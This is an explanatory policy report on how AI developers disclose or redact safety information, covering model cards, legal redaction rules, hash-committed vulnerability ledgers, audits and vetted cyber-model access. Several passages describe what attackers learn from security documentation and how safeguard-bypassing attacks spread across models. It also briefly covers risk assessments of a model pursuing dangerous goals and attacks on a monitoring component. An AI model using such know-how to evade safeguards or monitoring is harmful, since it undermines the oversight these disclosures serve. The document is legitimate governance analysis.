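Kale and colleagues also read the public documentation of 14 widely used image and video generators to see whether it covered these risks. Nine had a model card or system card. The other five, Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Runway's Gen 4.5, Pika and Luma, had no public card. Only the cards for OpenAI's Sora and Sora 2 discussed child safety and abuse material. A third, for DALL-E 3, discussed sexual content in general. They warn that a generator without this documentation may still have safeguards.

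An offender would therefore have learned little from these cards. That could change if more developers described their protections. Those with strong protections have the most reason to publish, so as more of them do, offenders would have more reason to suspect that the silent developers have weak ones. A developer that stayed silent to avoid informing offenders might then attract them.

The law also affects who needs the information. In the United States it is illegal to generate such images deliberately, even to test a safeguard, so some developers test with harmless substitutes and others don't test at all. A company choosing an image generator cannot lawfully test it for this either, and depends on what the developer says. Offenders are already breaking the law and can simply try. Honest readers therefore learn more from a card than offenders do, but they have no lawful way to check whether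 it is true.

Kale and colleagues add that most abusive material made with AI comes from open-source models, which offenders can retrain. The important fact about those models is what the developer left out of the training data. An offender may avoid a model whose developer says it removed sexual content, but could be drawn to one whose developer admits removing nothing. Kale and colleagues still recommend that lawmakers require developers to disclose whether they filtered abuse material out of their training data.

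This seems right, because the danger comes from releasing an unprotected model, which offenders can discover without a card. Kale and colleagues also argue that disclosing safeguards is effective only if developers must have them before release. At present, a developer can publish a model without any. If a law or a hosting platform prevented that, far fewer cards would reveal an easy target.

### A security section for model cards

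In *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, Appel (2025) proposes adding much more security information to documentation, because many people who build AI systems know little about how others might attack them. Appel cites an interview study in which almost two thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24% had not heard of any of the common types of attack the interviewers mentioned.

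The format that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 has nine sections, none about security. Appel would add a tenth, with five headings. The table shows what a developer would write under each heading and how an attacker might use that information.

| Heading | What the developer would state | What an attacker might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | How sensitive the data is, how many people have access, and what an attacker could gain | Whether the target is worth the effort |
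| Training and evaluation data | Where the data came from, and whether the developer cleaned it or trained the model to resist attack | Which surrogate to prepare on |
| Model security | Which protective measures the developer applied, how far and by what methods | Which defences to expect |
| Stealing and inference attack mitigations | How many requests a user may send, and whether the developer monitors behaviour | How closely the developer is watching |
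| Security testing | Whether anyone has tested the model's security, and the results | Which weaknesses may remain |

Appel also suggests new questions for datasheets, the equivalent documents for datasets, including a request for a list of known successful attacks on the data. The list would warn developers before they trained a model on data that somebody had already tampered with.

Appel acknowledges that such information might help attackers, particularly when the model is public or open source. This risk differs a good deal among the five headings. Fenaux and colleagues measured the value of the fact a developer would disclose under the second heading, and found that it was worth very little for image classifiers. Nobody has made a similar measurement for the other four. Test results that describe an unrepaired weakness are probably the most dangerous, because an attacker could act on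 them directly.

The people who fill in the card may also not know the answers, and may leave gaps or write something false. A false claim of protection could do more harm than an empty section, since a customer might rely on it. Appel expects many developers to ignore the new section, as they do the existing ones.

Much of the benefit Appel hopes for would come from writing the section, even if nobody published it. A developer who has to state what protections a model has may notice that it has none. Kale and colleagues likewise describe filling in a card as a natural point to pause and assess the safeguards. Customers and attackers benefit only if they can read the section.

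Appel proposes an experiment to test whether the section works. An organisation would require some of its staff to use it, and testers would then attack the systems of both groups in the same ways and compare how often they succeeded. This would show whether writing about security makes developers more careful. Giving the completed sections to half of the testers would also show how much publishing them helps attackers.

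## Publishing with parts withheld or delayed

A developer whose testers have found an unrepaired weakness can redact the dangerous passages from the test report before publishing it, or delay publication until the weakness is repaired. The developer can also publish a hash of the report, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal its contents. Once the report is released, readers can use the hash to confirm that the developer already had the report when it published the hash.

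Withholding or delaying parts of a publication hides embarrassing information just as well as dangerous information, and readers cannot tell which a blacked-out paragraph contains. A developer can make it harder for itself to abuse these methods by marking each gap, giving a reason, setting a date for publication and letting an independent reviewer read the original.

### What to leave out

*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala and colleagues, September 2025) gives a general rule for system cards. A developer should publish the system's design, evaluation methods and general hazards. It should share exact exploit details, including the prompts its testers used and the thresholds at which its filters react, only through trusted channels. This division seems sensible because a customer can usually decide whether to buy a system without seeing the prompt that once defeated it.

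The rule can be difficult to apply. Sidhpurwala and colleagues illustrate their cards with an invented health chatbot that gives dangerous advice when users frame their questions in a certain way. After the repair, the public changelog names the type of framing and describes what the filter now looks for. A hospital would want this information, but it is close to what a developer would withhold under the rule. Publishing the entry is defensible mainly because the developer has already made the repair, but repairs to models are often unreliable.

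Sidhpurwala and colleagues say developers also fear disclosure because readers may take a documented risk as evidence of negligence. An unrepaired flaw is both dangerous and embarrassing, so the two motives often lead a developer to cut the same paragraph. Under the rule, a developer at least has no excuse for cutting a poor overall test score. A detailed breakdown of failures, such as the hypothetical table of refusals by language, is harder to judge.

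### STREAM

Reports on tests of chemical and biological knowledge need the most careful cutting, because the test questions themselves may be hazardous. McCaslin and colleagues' *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting such tests. Its first version has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting. The categories cover the test's relevance to a real threat, how it was built and scored, how hard testers tried to bring out the model's full ability, the model's results, comparison results from people or other models, and the developer's interpretation.

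Most of the information readers need to interpret a test score is harmless to publish. If a report says only that a model scored 60% on 200 biology questions, readers can't tell whether to worry. The developer could make the score meaningful without revealing any questions by adding that specialists scored 40%, that the questions concerned practical laboratory problems, that testers switched the safeguards off, and that the developer had decided beforehand to add protections if the model beat the specialists.

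McCaslin and colleagues intend the standard both as a checklist for developers and as a way for outsiders to judge existing reports. Omissions are easier to notice when a checklist states what a report should contain. If a report meets 20 of the 28 criteria, a critic can ask specifically about the other eight.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the STREAM standard with three developers' reports from spring 2025, before the standard existed. It notes that several developers already share many details of their tests with outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes. Those developers still have to decide how much of this material to make public. However, STREAM concerns the quality of reporting, so a developer could describe a poor test in full detail.

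### The Mythos Preview documents

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it kept the model from general release but published a system card and a separate risk report. It also briefed the government and helped other companies repair flaws the model had found. An editorial in Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) praised this approach.

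Anthropic's risk report, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), examines whether the model might, on its own initiative, do things that later contribute to serious harm. It rates the risk as very low, but higher than for previous models. According to the introduction, Anthropic removed text that it expected to increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". Technical employees, including an internal team that stress-tests the report, could read the full version, and Anthropic promised to show it to some external reviewers. It said it would ask all reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate.

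The second ground leaves Anthropic a good deal of discretion, since the company weighs its own commercial interest against the public's. For example, the report argues that Mythos Preview probably lacks dangerous goals partly because earlier Claude models lacked them and the relevant parts of its development were similar enough for that evidence to carry over. In a footnote at this point, Anthropic says it removed some content to protect intellectual property. To judge the argument, an outsider would need to know how similar the development was, but readers cannot tell how much text is missing or whether it would strengthen or weaken the argument.

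Anthropic did, however, include material that it had an obvious reason to hide. It admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and said that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. Three days later it corrected the report to say that its testers had attacked only one key component of a monitoring system, not the whole system, and recorded the change in a public changelog. It also noted in the system card's changelog that it had removed a quotation wrongly attributed to Mythos Preview.

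Anthropic has marked other cuts less informatively. In the contents list of a February 2026 risk report, it labeled one entry only "Appendix redacted", so readers can tell that an appendix is missing but not what it was about.

### Redaction in law

California, New York and the European Union now have rules on what the largest developers must publish, and all three allow redactions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If the developer of such a model has over $500 million in annual revenue, it must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments.

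According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer may make redactions "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in any published version, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", and keep the unredacted information for five years.

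New York's RAISE Act has almost the same clause, because the state amended the law to bring it closer to California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), also lets a new state office add publication requirements, such as rules on what a developer must reveal after an incident. A large developer that fails to publish a compliant document can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

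The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), these providers publish summaries of their framework and model reports when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that could make safety or security mitigations less effective.

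| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What large developers publish | Safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | The same | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary |
| Grounds for withholding | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | Effectiveness of safeguards and security, sensitive commercial information |
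| Must the developer explain the cuts? | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | The same | Not under the publication clause |
| What it must keep | Unredacted information for five years | The same | Detailed technical documentation for at least ten years |

The American laws are better for the public in this respect, because a reader can see where a document has gaps. In a summary, readers can't tell what the developer removed for security from what it left out for brevity. A European developer is also allowed to publish nothing about a new model that qualifies as at least about as safe as an existing one. But the EU's AI Office can demand more, including detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the code's transparency chapter has a similar arrangement, in which developers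 supply documents to the AI Office on request and publication is only recommended.

SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a document to keep the full text, but it doesn't require any official to read it. An analysis for the California Legislature said the bill takes a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to ensure safety. Unchecked redaction weakens that approach. A developer that redacted text to mislead readers about a catastrophic risk might violate the law's separate ban on misleading statements. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and someone would first have to discover what the developer had removed. Illinois has gone further and will require independent audits.

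Both states also keep some information from the public altogether. Developers in California must report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and those in New York within 72 hours. They also send summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The public cannot obtain either kind of document through a records request and will have to rely on anonymised annual reports, which begin in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

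### Telling the fixer first

The usual way to delay publication of a software flaw is coordinated disclosure. The person who finds the flaw tells the software's maker privately, sets a deadline, and publishes the details once the flaw is fixed or the deadline passes, whichever comes first. The deadline keeps the maker from delaying publication indefinitely. This works well when one organisation can make the repair. For example, Microsoft's researchers reported a flaw in Anthropic's tool, and Anthropic fixed it within a week.

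Anthropic now finds far more flaws in other people's software than in its own. Its policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, sets a 90-day deadline for flaws reported before January 2027. From then on, the deadline for newly reported flaws will usually be 30 days for the more serious ones and 45 for the rest. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch appears before publishing the full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch.

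Shorter deadlines make sense if someone else is likely to find the same flaw soon, but maintainers are struggling to keep up. In the email *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) quotes a total of 1,596 reported flaws in May. According to Anthropic (2026), the total had reached 5,087 by 2 November, and maintainers had patched 629 of them, about one in eight. Some of the reports were recent, but under a 30-day deadline Anthropic may still often have to choose between publishing details of an unpatched flaw and extending its own deadline.

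Coordinated disclosure also depends on the finder and the fixer being different parties, so that the finder can publish if the fixer stalls. When a developer finds a problem with its own model, nobody else sets a deadline and the report may come late, as Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro did. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* makes a similar complaint. Anthropic's policy requires such a discussion when it releases a significantly more capable model, and the two sides disagree about when that release took place. Anthropic counts the model as deployed by the announcement on 7 April, when it also published the documents, while the critic argues that the duty arose earlier. SB 53 solves part of this problem by requiring a developer to publish its report before or when it makes the model available to third parties for use.

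### Flaws that many models share

An attack that gets past one language model's safeguards may also work on models from other companies. Whoever finds it then has to warn every developer, and any one of them could leak it. Suppose, with invented figures, that each developer has an 80% chance of finishing a repair within 90 days and a 98% chance of keeping the secret until then. If ten developers act independently, there is about an 11% chance that all of them finish in time and about an 82% chance that none of them leaks the attack.

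The finder also has no good date to publish. Waiting for the slowest developer could take years, while publishing after 90 days would probably expose the users of several unrepaired models. For open-weight models, even a quick repair leaves the old copies in circulation. A delay is still useful if it gives people time to strengthen defences outside the model, such as filters on a company's service.

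Developers have only partly solved the problem of reporting flaws that affect several AI services. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks anyone who finds such a flaw to report it separately to each organisation, which leaves the finder to coordinate the reports. An earlier Anthropic proposal, *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, called for a process for developers to tell each other about significant risks and the measures against them. One report could then reach every participant. But a shared record of unrepaired weaknesses would be a valuable target for attackers, and developers outside the arrangement would not receive the reports.

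Anthropic's policy for flaws in ordinary software allows for the same difficulty. If a finding affects many projects at once, the company aims to give every maintainer the information and support they need before it publishes, without promising a date.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

A weakness in a widely used encryption method is an extreme case of a flaw that many people must help fix. Standards bodies have to agree on a replacement, programmers have to add it to their software, and everyone using the old method has to switch. In the meantime, an eavesdropper can store encrypted messages and read them once an attack becomes practical.

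In July 2026, Anthropic could publish two such findings immediately because neither affected any system in use and nobody needed time to prepare. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a new digital signature method meant to withstand quantum computers, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought this an ideal time for AI to become good at breaking codes in public, because the world is only now choosing its next generation of encryption. A designer can drop a flawed method much more easily before it is adopted than afterward.

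Publication also let others check the findings, though the HAWK attack is easier to check than the AES result. Green explains in Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack on a weaker version of HAWK takes a few hours. Anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is a subtler improvement in speed. A computer-checked proof can help verify it, but experts still have to confirm that the proof establishes the right theorem.

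OpenAI and Anthropic have handled more recent findings differently. The companies told the US government about weaknesses they had found. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Their joint statement of 5 December announced no pause. In it, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

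Outsiders have to take that assurance on trust as long as the findings stay secret, whereas in July they could check for themselves. The government also has mixed interests. The National Security Agency protects American government systems, but it also intercepts foreign communications, and a weakness that nobody else knows about is useful for that. The public can't tell whether a request for secrecy is meant to protect those systems or to help with interception.

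In an essay that month, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for disclosing such findings carefully but not slowing the research. Goldwasser reasoned that nobody can assume the discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. This is a strong argument against a pause, which would leave the weaknesses in place while others looked for them. It supports immediate publication less well, because a short delay can still help if the people who maintain the affected systems learn of the problem first, though warning all of them would come close to telling everyone.

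### A small example of a hash commitment

A hash function turns any document into a fixed-length string of characters. The same document always gives the same string, but recovering the document from the string is impractical.

Suppose a researcher discovers that every camera of a certain model accepts the factory password "admin". Publishing the password would let strangers watch through the cameras, so the researcher publishes only its hash. The table shows the start of the hash for this word and two others, computed with SHA-256, a standard hash function.

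| Word | First eight of 64 characters |
|---|---|
| admin | 8c6976e5 |
| password | 5e884898 |
| 123456 | 8d969eef |

Once the manufacturer has fixed the cameras, the researcher reveals the word, and anyone can compute its hash and check that it matches the published one. A bluffer who had published the first hash could not later claim to have meant "password", because that word has a different hash.

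Publishing the hash of a common password can reveal the password, because an attacker could compute the hashes of the thousand most common passwords in less than a second and find the match. The researcher should therefore add a long string of random characters to the password before computing the hash, and reveal the password and the string later. A long, detailed document is usually hard enough to guess without the added string.

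The hash function must also make it impractical to find two documents with the same hash. Otherwise, the researcher could prepare both and choose later which one to reveal. No such weakness is known in commonly used functions, but if one were found, it would undermine every commitment that relied on the affected function.

A hash proves that somebody had a document, but it doesn't prove that the document is true or force anyone to reveal it. A dishonest forecaster could publish hashes of two opposite predictions and later reveal only the correct one, so readers need a complete list of the hashes a person has published.

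### Anthropic's ledger of unpatched flaws

Anthropic withheld details of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found, nearly all of which were still unpatched when it announced the model. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) acknowledged in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that this made some of their claims difficult to verify. They published hashes of reports and attack programs "to hold ourselves accountable", and promised to replace each hash with the underlying document within 135 days of telling the affected party. An appendix lists hashes for flaws in web browsers, operating systems, a phone's lock screen and a program that runs virtual machines.

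Those few hashes did little to support the larger claim that the model had found thousands of serious flaws. Flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complained that the cybersecurity section of the 244-page system card gave no count of new flaws, no list of them and no false-alarm rate. The launch post did give some figures, including that contractors who reviewed 198 reports agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them.

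Anthropic has since published much more, including flaws in Linux, FreeBSD and OpenSSL. Its dashboard includes a ledger with 7,349 entries as of 2 November. By then, outside security firms working for Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 suspected flaws and confirmed 94.2% of them. Patches are stronger evidence that a flaw is real than the firms' judgement, because the maintainers who write them don't work for Anthropic.

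The ledger reveals each flaw in stages. Before Anthropic reports the flaw to the maintainer, the entry shows only a hash and a date. After the report, it also shows the flaw's status, severity and discovery date. The software's name appears only when the disclosure period ends. Readers can then download the original record and compute its hash, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains. The record includes a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it and a separate hash of the attack program.

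Anthropic never removes a hash from the ledger, which guards against the forecaster's trick. It can withdraw an entry, for example because the flaw was already known, but the entry stays on the list, marked as withdrawn. If Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing the flaw, outsiders never learn what the entry contained. Anthropic also corrected three of its totals downward between October and November, after it found that many of the reported flaws were duplicates and withdrew some others.

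In June, the security company VulnCheck called the ledger a meaningful first step but said the real test of Anthropic's commitment would come over the next 30 days, as 168 findings reached the 90-day deadline. The headline totals for November include reports and patches but not deadlines met, so readers have to check the individual entries to see how Anthropic did.

The dates are the ledger's weakest part. Anthropic takes each commitment's date from its own records and says this date can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. An entry alone therefore doesn't prove when Anthropic knew of a flaw. But someone who saved a copy of the ledger in June can prove that a particular hash was listed by then.

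SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a developer that redacts a published document to keep the unredacted text for five years, but the public has no independent way to tell whether the developer has altered it in the meantime. If the developer published a hash of the full document alongside the redacted one, a court or regulator that later obtained the full version could check that it was the original, but neither law's redaction clause requires this.

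## Showing the full record to a few

A developer that publishes a redacted report can still show the full version to selected outsiders. Auditors may read internal documents, vetted users may get a stronger model with fewer safeguards, and rival developers may receive private warnings about attacks. The public then depends on these people, so it matters who chooses them and what they are allowed to say.

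| Who gets access | What they see | Who chooses them | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Internal documents, unreleased models, staff | Usually the developer | A summary or a redacted report |
| Vetted users | A strong model with fewer safeguards | The developer, sometimes with a government | Totals from the developer, and details of some flaws after repair |
| Other developers | Warnings about attacks and weaknesses | The members of the exchange | Very little |

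### What an auditor would see

Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea of a transparency-security trade-off from arms control. A country that wants proof that its rival is keeping a treaty needs to inspect the sites the rival most wants to hide. Similarly, the logs and test results that would show whether an AI company is telling the truth often contain trade secrets and details useful to an attacker. Redaction hides the sensitive parts from every reader. Brundage and colleagues would instead give the full record to a few independent auditors, who would check the company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry practice.

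They propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs are their own very uncertain estimates.

| Level | Length | What auditors see | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
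| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, records of decisions, staff | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years | All models and training data, and anything else they ask for | Collusion, tampered hardware | Several million a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million a year |

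Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level for every company within about a year of the state of the art, and the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Among the first audits at the lowest level, they count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models. The two highest levels were not yet feasible when they wrote in January 2026.

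One proposal is for auditors to examine the whole company, because a finding about one model can be correct and still mislead. The company may internally use a version with fewer safeguards, or loosen a filter the day after the test. An audit's conclusions should therefore lapse when the conditions behind them change.

Simple ways to protect the company's secrets include background checks on auditors, dividing the material among several of them, and requiring them to read it on the premises. There are also technical methods. In one pilot, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used sealed hardware to run tests without either side revealing its secrets to the other, but they tested only small systems that were not in commercial use.

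Under the proposal, the company's board and senior executives would get the full audit report, and regulators would get it in some cases. The public would get a summary of the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions, and the auditor would attest that the summary was fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions.

### Few readers, chosen by the company

A handful of auditors may miss things that a large public would notice. Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor with full access has a 60% chance of spotting a serious fault, and each reader of the public report has a 2% chance. Working independently, 46 readers would do as well as the auditor. But if the company has cut the paragraph that reveals the fault, readers won't find it, however many there are. A second, independent auditor would raise the chance from 60% to 84%, which is a good reason to use more than one.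 Brundage and colleagues call for several teams only at the two highest levels.

A company may also choose an auditor it expects to be lenient. Financial auditing has long had this problem, and Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. They would forbid payment that depends on the audit's result but doubt this is enough, since an auditor may still want next year's contract. They also suggest waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and an official body that could inspect auditors' work and withdraw their credentials.

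Auditors are harder to keep independent when there are so few leading developers. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees is often considered a threat to its independence. An auditor that worked only for leading AI developers would need at least seven clients, paying about equally, to keep each below 15%. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI may need a higher limit, and they wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards systems in which the audited company does not pay the auditor directly. Some of the group work for organisations that test or certify products, such as Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and could gain business from an auditing requirement.

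Confidential findings may also lead to nothing. In private tests, government institutes in the UK and the US did find safety problems that developers then fixed before release, but those developers had agreed to the tests. Brundage and colleagues concede that existing laws contain few substantive safety standards, so an auditor may only be able to confirm that a company followed its own weak policy. They suggest that governments require audits before buying AI services, which would give companies a commercial reason to act on the findings.

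### The Illinois audits

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of AI developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that SB 315, signed in July 2026, uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as California's law. From January 2028, developers above both thresholds must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have followed the law's rules on safety frameworks and publication.

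The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence in the safety of such models, and the lead auditor must sign the report. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that signatures improve financial audits.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, gives the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must describe any material departure from the rules, assess the developer's internal controls, and disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest.

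Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, which gives the public more than the summary Brundage and colleagues suggest. The developer also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and under the Senate text they can request only a redacted copy. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who routinely sees the full record.

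An unfavourable audit carries no penalty, but it could reveal a violation that does. The Illinois attorney general can seek the same maximum penalties as in New York, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework. The law firm Wilson Sonsini thinks the audit requirement makes the Illinois law more vulnerable to a federal challenge than the laws in California and New York. Illinois will accept compliance with an equivalent federal system instead, provided it also includes independent audits.

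### Vetted access to cyber models

Vetted users who get access to a capability don't necessarily learn anything about how the developer tested it. OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), individuals who passed an automated identity check could use existing models with fewer obstacles to security work. In April the company began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added higher tiers for people willing to prove that they were defenders. The highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests and can analyse a program without its source code.

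OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* still prohibits admitted users from stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without authorisation. OpenAI may also restrict the model for customers whose use it cannot monitor, so a defender who wants these capabilities may have to give up some privacy.

Anthropic began with a much smaller group of about 50 organisations, which received Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing in April. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that roughly 150 more could join if they met its requirements. In October the company merged Glasswing with a programme for vetted users of its other models. The table combines the accounts in CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*.

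| Tier | Who can apply | Main checks | Work allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Identity | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws |
| Red Team | Organisations only | Company identity, secure logins | The above, plus authorised test attacks |
| Specialized | A small group authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight control | Joint vetting with the US government | Almost anything |

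Existing Glasswing members are moving into the third tier. Because the US government has a role in that tier, a foreign power company may need American approval to test its own grid with the strongest tools.

### What the vetted users found

Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic found about 5,500 more in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of these had a high or critical severity rating. The partners' figures came from only 33 organisations, and Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher. According to Punto Informatico, developers had released over 9,300 patches, or about one for every 14 flaws.

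The public cannot check most of these figures, because the partners examined their own software and reported the results to Anthropic. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem" and found it strange that so few of the flaws had been patched. But Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws.

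Outsiders can check flaws in open-source software once they are public, and these checks have contradicted some of the model's severity ratings. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) examines 27 flaws listed in the public vulnerability catalogue by May. The model had rated eight of them critical, but independent scorers and the software's maintainers agreed with only one of those ratings. In one case, the attacker would already have needed a privileged internal credential, and the model's rating had not accounted for this. The number rated high or critical fell less sharply, from 23 to 17. The sample is small, and the software security company that compiled the figures sells related products, but the result is a reason to be cautious about severity ratings that only insiders have seen.

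Private discovery can also leave other people with much of the work of checking and fixing flaws. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck counted 5,276 distinct, valid flaws in Anthropic's public ledger in November, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Anthropic's own count of fixed flaws was higher, at 629, but still low. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, had analysed 34 of the 45 reports he received and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities.

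Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged in May that checking and patching flaws had become harder than finding them. The company has since released a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves, and has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything at once. Both get the information to people who can fix the flaws, but leave them to weed out the false alarms.

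OpenAI has reported smaller numbers that are easier to check. *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* says that the EU's cybersecurity agency used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software used by EU institutions, and that fixes for all four are public. Poland's national cyber response team used the models to help find six flaws in one manufacturer's router software, and confirmed that the manufacturer's fixes stopped the attacks the team had observed. OpenAI selected both examples as successes, so they show that vetted access can lead to repairs but not how often it does.

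### Defenders without access

Organisations outside these programmes may fall behind both attackers and better-connected defenders. Cal.com's chief executive complained of this when the company had no access to Mythos. OpenAI says it does not want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and prefers objective criteria and automated checks. Such checks can admit many more people than a list of invited partners. But OpenAI still writes the criteria, and an attacker with a convincing identity may pass.

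Small defenders may also lack the money or staff to use a strong model. In September OpenAI announced a $1 billion commitment to subsidise access, training and support for essential services (OpenAI, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). It had already approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces for Daybreak, its restricted service for defenders. Daybreak has two tiers, one offering general models with adjusted safeguards and the other offering specialised cyber models (WAM, *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity initiative*, 2026).

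Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) notes that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants recipients to use within six months. The offer covers water systems, local governments, small banks and open-source projects, starting in the United States. It could help a water utility that has never had its code reviewed, but the utility will need other funding to continue once the credit runs out. An open-weight model, like the one Hugging Face used after its break-in, avoids the vetting and dependence on one supplier.

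The main argument for restricting access is that it gives defenders a head start. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this a "defender's window" before strong offensive capabilities become widely available. Open-weight models trail by only a few months, so defenders without access benefit only if the flaws found by those with access are patched in that time.

### Private warnings between developers

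The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, lets developers warn each other. In March 2025 it announced that all its members, by then including Amazon and Meta, had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats against them, and capabilities that could endanger the public. If one member finds an attack that works on several models, it can tell the others without publishing the method.

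The forum's small size makes leaks less likely. If each developer has a 98% chance of keeping a secret, the invented figure used earlier, all six would keep it about 89% of the time, compared with 82% for ten. But xAI and the Chinese makers of leading open-weight models were not among the six, so their users could remain exposed.

The public knows that the exchange exists but not whether a particular warning led to a fix, so a developer that ignored a warning would face no public criticism. Members might also hesitate to report embarrassing weaknesses to their competitors. An auditor with access to the warnings could check what each company did about them and publish how many each had resolved, without describing the attacks.

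### Protection for people who report flaws

Outside researchers also find flaws, but a developer may treat their tests as misuse. Its terms of service may let it close the researchers' accounts, and the researchers may fear a lawsuit if they publish. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed standard forms for reporting AI flaws, rules for acceptable testing, and legal protection for researchers who follow those rules. It also proposed a shared system for sending each report to everyone affected by the flaw, which would reach beyond the members of a private forum.

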